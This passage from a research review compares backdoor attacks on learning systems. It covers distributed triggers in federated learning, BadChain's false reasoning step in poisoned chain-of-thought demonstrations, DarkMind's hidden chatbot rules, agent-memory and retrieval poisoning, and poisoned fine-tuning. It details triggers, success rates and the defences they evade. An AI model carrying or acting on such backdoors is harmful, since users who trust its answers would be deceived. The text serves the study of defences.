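Lian and colleagues confirmed the DBA paper's claim that the full trigger works better than any single piece, but found a much smaller difference than the paper's heat maps suggested. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone succeeded at least 80% of the time. No model in the study needed all four pieces.

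Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements, because Lian's team reported the result for the best of four pieces over a whole test set, while the heat maps covered only three digits. Training also differed. The new result comes from repeated updates of ordinary size and depends on how long each attacker trains. Still, the heat maps now look like poor evidence that the model learns one composite trigger.

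The two papers also report different results for moving the pieces to the four corners of the image, which weakened the attack in the DBA paper. Lian and colleagues found that the corners were the best layout for splitting the trigger on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, after 100 honest rounds, four attackers with pieces were 9.6 points behind the full trigger in the compact layout but 16.6 points ahead in the corners. In the corners, they were also ahead with VGG-11, on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and, by a small margin, on German traffic signs.

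The DBA paper tested trigger pieces in the corners with a few enlarged updates, while the new study used a long series of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, its attackers also made six passes over their local data. On the small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, with only two passes, the corner pieces ended the attack about 63 points behind the full trigger, and the researchers did not repeat that test with more training. If each piece works as a trigger by itself, the network does not have to connect distant pieces, the difficulty the DBA team suspected. But moving the bars to the corners changes both the distance between them and their position in the image, so the study cannot show which matters.

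The new evidence mostly goes against the claim that DBA is better at evading filters. Lian and colleagues tested three defences on CIFAR-10: Multi-Krum; FLAME, which groups similar updates, discards outliers and adds noise; and FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from clean data. Four attackers using the full trigger succeeded 9.4% to 27.7% of the time, while four using pieces of it succeeded 3.0% to 8.8% of the time. The filters accepted updates trained on pieces no more often than updates trained on the full trigger. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all three defences kept the success rate of every version of the attack below 3%.

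These experiments did not include RFA or FoolsGold, the rules in the DBA paper's main defence tests. BackFed tested both with equal shares of malicious clients, and the fixed trigger outperformed the distributed one under each. DBA's reported success against these defences may therefore reflect its use of a single attacker as the baseline.

Splitting the trigger did help the attack survive Neural Cleanse, a method of repairing a finished model that reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it. With the trigger spread over the corners, the attack success rate after repair was 58.4% for models trained on pieces of it and 35.4% for models trained on the full trigger. The repair also reduced accuracy on clean images by about six points in both cases.

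All of these findings concern small patches on images, and the study did not test DBA's results on loan data. It also used only five seeds, so even if all five agree on the direction of an effect, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625. Lian and colleagues added 365 of the 875 runs after seeing the main results. They label the evidence from these runs, which include the corner layouts, the scaled replication and the repair tests, as exploratory. They did not tune the single attacker separately, which may have exaggerated the benefit of adding attackers, but the effect is so consistent that this alone is unlikely to explain it.

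### DBA as a standard test

Researchers regularly test new defences against DBA and use it as a baseline for new attacks. Lian and colleagues examined 15 peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 that do this, 11 about defences and four about attacks. The sample includes the paper by Fang and Chen and one on FedGame, a 2023 defence that Li developed with Ramasubramanian, Poovendran and others. The sample comes from major conferences, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

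Four of the papers do not report how many clients carry out the attack, and eight do not report whether those clients join every round or are selected at random. Only one reports whether the malicious updates are scaled. Since these choices can determine whether DBA works at all, a low success rate may reflect a weak version of the attack as much as a strong defence.

None of the 15 papers tested single pieces of the trigger, so their evaluations could have missed a defence that suppressed the full trigger but left one piece working. Lian's team checked for this after applying three repair methods to CIFAR-10 models and found no case in which a piece still worked after the full trigger had stopped working.

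## BadChain and backdoors in prompted reasoning, 2023 to 2026

A DBA attacker has to take part in training, which customers of a commercial language model cannot do. But customers do write the prompt, which may include demonstrations (worked examples that show the model how to do a task). In 2023, *DecodingTrust*, an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose authors include Li and Chulin Xie, tested whether doctored demonstrations could plant a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger to the questions in some demonstrations and changes the answers to those questions. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) groups this attack with BadChain because neither needs further training of the model.

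The attack works on some simple tasks. In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran it on two Llama 2 models as part of a comparison of 12 attacks. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, the models gave the attacker's label to 92% to 93% of them. On news stories with four possible topics, the rate was 22% to 27%, about what it would be if the attack had no effect.

Xiang and colleagues found that the earlier attack also fails on problems that take several steps to solve. Its success rate never exceeded 18.3% across four models and six reasoning benchmarks, and poisoning more of the demonstrations did not help. They presented BadChain as an attack that works on these problems, first at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop on backdoors and then at ICLR 2024.

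### The false reasoning step

In chain-of-thought prompting, the demonstrations include reasoning steps, so that the model reasons in steps itself. Xiang and colleagues write one demonstration as

$$d_k = [q_k,\, x_k^{(1)}, \ldots, x_k^{(M_k)},\, a_k]$$

where $q_k$ is a question, $x_k^{(1)}$ to $x_k^{(M_k)}$ are the reasoning steps and $a_k$ is the correct answer. BadChain changes some of the demonstrations to

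$$\tilde{d}_k = [\tilde{q}_k,\, x_k^{(1)}, \ldots, x_k^{(M_k)},\, x^*,\, \tilde{a}_k], \qquad \tilde{q}_k = [q_k, t]$$

In a poisoned demonstration, the trigger $t$ follows the question. The original, correct steps remain, but an extra step, $x^*$, leads from the correct result to the attacker's answer, $\tilde{a}_k$. The attacker also adds $t$ to the user's question. Clean demonstrations show the model how to answer when there is no trigger.

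In the paper's main example, a user asks for a forecast of a country's economic output. The model gets every step right up to the correct answer, 20.8284, but then adds a final step that multiplies it by 2.1 and answers with roughly 43.74.

Xiang and colleagues argue that *DecodingTrust*'s attack fails because a capable model is unlikely to give an answer that contradicts a coherent chain of reasoning. BadChain's extra reasoning step removes the contradiction. To check this, they asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger phrase while solving grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. In most cases it described the phrase as a signal to multiply the result by 2.1. When given *DecodingTrust*'s demonstrations instead, it replied that the phrase had no significant role, and seemed to detect that some of the example answers had been altered inconsistently.

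The attacker needs access to both the demonstrations and the user's question. The researchers used two kinds of trigger: a string of symbols resembling a face and a rare phrase suggested by a language model. They wanted triggers with little connection to the question, so that the model would associate them only with the extra step.

### Success rates on four models

The experiments covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. GSM8K, ASDiv and the easier algebra questions from the MATH competition set are benchmarks of maths problems. CSQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, StrategyQA has true-or-false questions, and Letter has tasks that involve joining the last letters of several words. The attack was designed to multiply the answers to maths problems by 2.1, shift each CSQA answer to the next letter, flip the true-or-false answers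 and reverse the order of the joined letters.

The team tested BadChain with standard chain-of-thought prompting and with self-consistency, in which the model answers ten times and the most common answer is chosen. In 41 of 48 combinations of model, benchmark and trigger, BadChain succeeded at least as often with self-consistency as without it.

The paper reports two success rates, ASR and ASRt. ASR is meant to show whether the backdoor was activated, and includes responses that contain the false step but end in a different answer from the attacker's. ASRt counts only responses with the exact target answer. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake and then multiplies by 2.1, the response counts toward ASR but not ASRt. The ASR averages below are the published ones, and the other two columns are averages calculated from the detailed results.

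| Model | Accuracy without an attack | ASR | ASRt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% | 83.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 66.4% | 87.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 | 57.9% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

ASR and ASRt differ most on hard problems. For GPT-4 on MATH, ASR was between 82% and 99%, while ASRt was between 47% and 69%. On the same problems, Llama 2 had an ASR of at least 82% and an ASRt of at most 7%. The difference matters only to an attacker who wants a particular number, because the model has to be able to solve the problem first.

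ASRt can be misleading on StrategyQA because every wrong answer is also the target answer. The highest ASRt for *DecodingTrust*'s attack on this dataset was 42.4%, on PaLM 2. With the same demonstrations but no trigger, PaLM 2 failed to answer about 39% of the questions correctly.

Doctored demonstrations barely affected GPT-4's accuracy on questions without the trigger, but they sometimes greatly reduced the accuracy of weaker models. GPT-3.5 fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on MATH when the demonstrations used the symbol trigger, and Llama 2 fell from 49.6% to 30.5% on GSM8K when they used the phrase trigger.

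### Whether better reasoners are easier to attack

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. Their results on four models provide some support for this. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy and the highest attack success rate (ASR), and Llama 2 had the lowest of both. However, between PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, the more accurate model had the lower ASR, and the four models come from three companies and differ in much besides reasoning ability.

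*BackdoorLLM* tested five Llama models and reported a clear correlation between model size and vulnerability, but its results support this mainly for arithmetic. On all three maths benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter model had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the smallest model of the same generation. On the other three benchmarks, the largest Llama 2 model had a lower ASR than the smallest. Averaged over all six, both of these Llama 2 models had an ASR of 42%.

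The benchmark's results for Llama 2 70B also differ considerably from the original paper's. Xiang and colleagues' results average 72% with the symbol trigger and standard prompting. On CSQA, they measured 66.4%, compared with 12.9% in *BackdoorLLM*. The original tests of this model used only 100 to 229 questions per benchmark, while the later ones used the full datasets, but sample size seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The share of poisoned demonstrations may also have differed.

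Liu and colleagues agree that stronger models are more vulnerable. Their best evidence is that GPT-4o had a higher ASR than GPT-3.5 on all five reasoning datasets, although the difference on GSM8K was less than a point, 80.2% against 79.4%. But the much smaller Llama 3 8B had the highest ASR on GSM8K, 99.2%, and it was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o before the attack.

A more serious problem in both benchmarks is that the attack also makes models fail GSM8K questions that don't contain the trigger. In *ELBA-Bench*, the doctored demonstrations reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions from 72.5% to 4.6%. In *BackdoorLLM*, all five models scored between 0.8% and 4.0%. A model that gets nearly everything wrong with or without the trigger has no backdoor in the usual sense, and any user who tried a few ordinary questions would notice. The high success rates on GSM8K therefore show that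 models copy the extra step, but not that they do so only when the trigger is present.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy to prompts in which every demonstration was poisoned. Xiang and colleagues had also found that GPT-4's accuracy dropped to near zero as the poisoned share grew. But in their test of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K with the symbol trigger, they list all eight demonstrations as poisoned and report 69.0% accuracy on questions without the trigger. Liu and colleagues measured 4.6% for GPT-3.5. The two results are hard to reconcile, even allowing for different versions of the model.

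The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. On arithmetic, a better model follows the demonstrated pattern more reliably and reaches the exact target more often because it gets the earlier steps right. Better reasoning can also work against the attack. In one case where Xiang and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger, it calculated the attacker's answer, 126%, but discarded it as a percentage that made no sense in the problem.

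### Trigger position and shuffled steps

BadChain can be sensitive to where the trigger appears. In the main experiments, the demonstrations had the trigger at the end of the question, and the ASR for GPT-4 on GSM8K was 97.0%. When Xiang and colleagues left the demonstrations unchanged but moved the trigger in the user's question, the ASR fell to 6% with the trigger in the middle and 10% with it at the beginning. ASDiv showed a similar drop, while the rate on CSQA, StrategyQA and Letter stayed above 90% in both positions. The researchers point out that an attacker can find a suitable position with about 20 test questions. However, this requires control of the final prompt, because other software might otherwise move the trigger when it reformats the question.

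They also tried two defences that scramble the demonstrations before the model reads them. Methods that inspect training data or repair a model's weights don't work against BadChain, because it changes neither. Shuffle puts the reasoning steps within each demonstration in random order, and Shuffle++ mixes up all the words in those steps. The table shows the results for GPT-4 with the symbol trigger. The team measured accuracy separately, with clean demonstrations, to see how much the defences would reduce it for a user who was not under attack.

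| Benchmark | No defence: ASR, accuracy | Shuffle: ASR, accuracy | Shuffle++: ASR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0%, 91.2% | 37.7%, 83.6% | 0.4%, 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4%, 71.5% | 26.0%, 60.6% | 0.0%, 48.6% |
| CSQA | 99.6%, 86.2% | 63.4%, 86.4% | 5.3%, 82.4% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1%, 82.8% | 48.7%, 81.1% | 0.7%, 79.0% |

Xiang and colleagues call both defences, Shuffle and Shuffle++, ineffective overall. That is fair for maths, where more than a quarter of the attacks still worked under Shuffle and Shuffle++ ruined the model's accuracy. But on CSQA and StrategyQA, Shuffle++ nearly eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, a loss some users would accept.

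Later work on defences has concentrated on other attacks. *BackdoorLLM* tested seven defences against poisoned fine-tuning data but none against BadChain, because its authors found no public code for a suitable defence. Chain-of-Scrutiny, a defence from 2024, has the model reason through an input and checks whether its answer is consistent with that reasoning. BadChain is particularly hard for this method to detect because the wrong answer follows from the false step, so the check would have to recognise that nothing in the question justifies that step.

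### Objections to the threat model

A user who reads the model's output may notice an unexplained multiplication at the end. Xiang and colleagues call this a valid concern and answer it in an appendix. People often consult a model about problems they cannot solve themselves, so they may not recognise a bad step. Sometimes nobody reads the reasoning, because a program passes the answer straight to another program or the user has submitted thousands of questions at once.

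In *DarkMind*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead question the access that BadChain assumes the attacker has. They argue that attacks like BadChain are "a severe yet largely theoretical threat" because the attacker must intercept a user's question, choose a rare trigger and write demonstrations by hand. The need to alter the question is the strongest of these objections. Someone who can rewrite a question on its way to the model could change the numbers in it or ask for a wrong answer, without planting a backdoor. BadChain makes more sense for a dishonest prompt-writing service whose customers test the prompt on ordinary questions before relying on it. Even then, the attacker needs a way to get the trigger into later questions, because a rare phrase will almost never occur there by chance.

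In DarkMind, the attacker publishes a customised chatbot, like those in OpenAI's GPT Store, and hides a rule in the instructions that define it. The trigger can be something that appears in the model's own reasoning, such as a plus sign, so nobody has to alter the user's question.

Guo and colleagues compared the two attacks on GPT-4o by trying to make it answer "false" to any StrategyQA question that contained the word "of". DarkMind succeeded 93% of the time and BadChain 52%. Because there are only two possible answers, GPT-4o may have answered "false" to nearly 52% of the questions without an attack. BadChain is also designed to use unusual triggers, and "of" is a very common word.

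In a second comparison, both attacks used one of BadChain's rare phrases as the trigger. BadChain, with a single demonstration, succeeded 10% of the time on arithmetic and commonsense questions, while DarkMind, with no demonstrations, succeeded 96% of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute BadChain's poor result to the single demonstration. A lone poisoned example also gives the model no clean one to compare it with. DarkMind states its rule in words, so the model doesn't have to infer it from examples. The comparison is therefore good evidence that control over a chatbot's instructions is more useful to an attacker than control over one demonstration. It is weaker evidence about how BadChain performs with the full set of examples it was designed for.

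### Agents, reasoning models and poisoned training

Li's group later applied the idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker plants malicious examples in the memory that an agent searches for guidance, so that a question with the trigger brings them into the prompt. The attacker no longer has to write the prompt but still needs the trigger in the question. Liu and colleagues tested a related attack, PoisonedRAG, which adds false texts to a collection of documents that a model consults. It succeeded at least 90% of the time with each of nine models on three sets of questions. (The figures for two of the models are identical throughout, probably because of a copying error.)

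No published study appears to have tested BadChain on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. These models work through problems in steps without demonstrations, which removes the usual reason for including them in a prompt. The newest model in the BadChain experiments described here is GPT-4o, from 2024. Guo and colleagues did test DarkMind on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Given a hidden rule to multiply the result of a GSM8K problem by a set factor, o1 produced the attacker's answer every time the trigger was active, compared with 79.5% of the time for GPT-3.5. This fits the pattern of better models carrying out the false step more reliably, but DarkMind used a written rule, so the result does not show whether o1 would learn the same behaviour from poisoned examples.

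Poisoning a language model's training data requires different access from poisoning its prompt and has longer-lasting effects. An attacker who poisons training documents, as in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, never sees a user's prompt, and the backdoor reaches everyone who uses the model. In one of *BackdoorLLM*'s fine-tuning experiments, a poisoned Llama 2 model refused 94.5% of requests with the trigger and 2.5% of those without it. Deleting a prompt does not remove such a backdoor, and further fine-tuning reduced the average success of five refusal attacks from 84% to 38%. Poisoned training can also target a model's reasoning. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned several open reasoning models, including smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, on data in which 10% to 40% of the examples were poisoned. When the trigger was present, the models produced needlessly long reasoning,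 in one case more than 17 times the normal length on a set of maths problems, but their final answers stayed largely the same.
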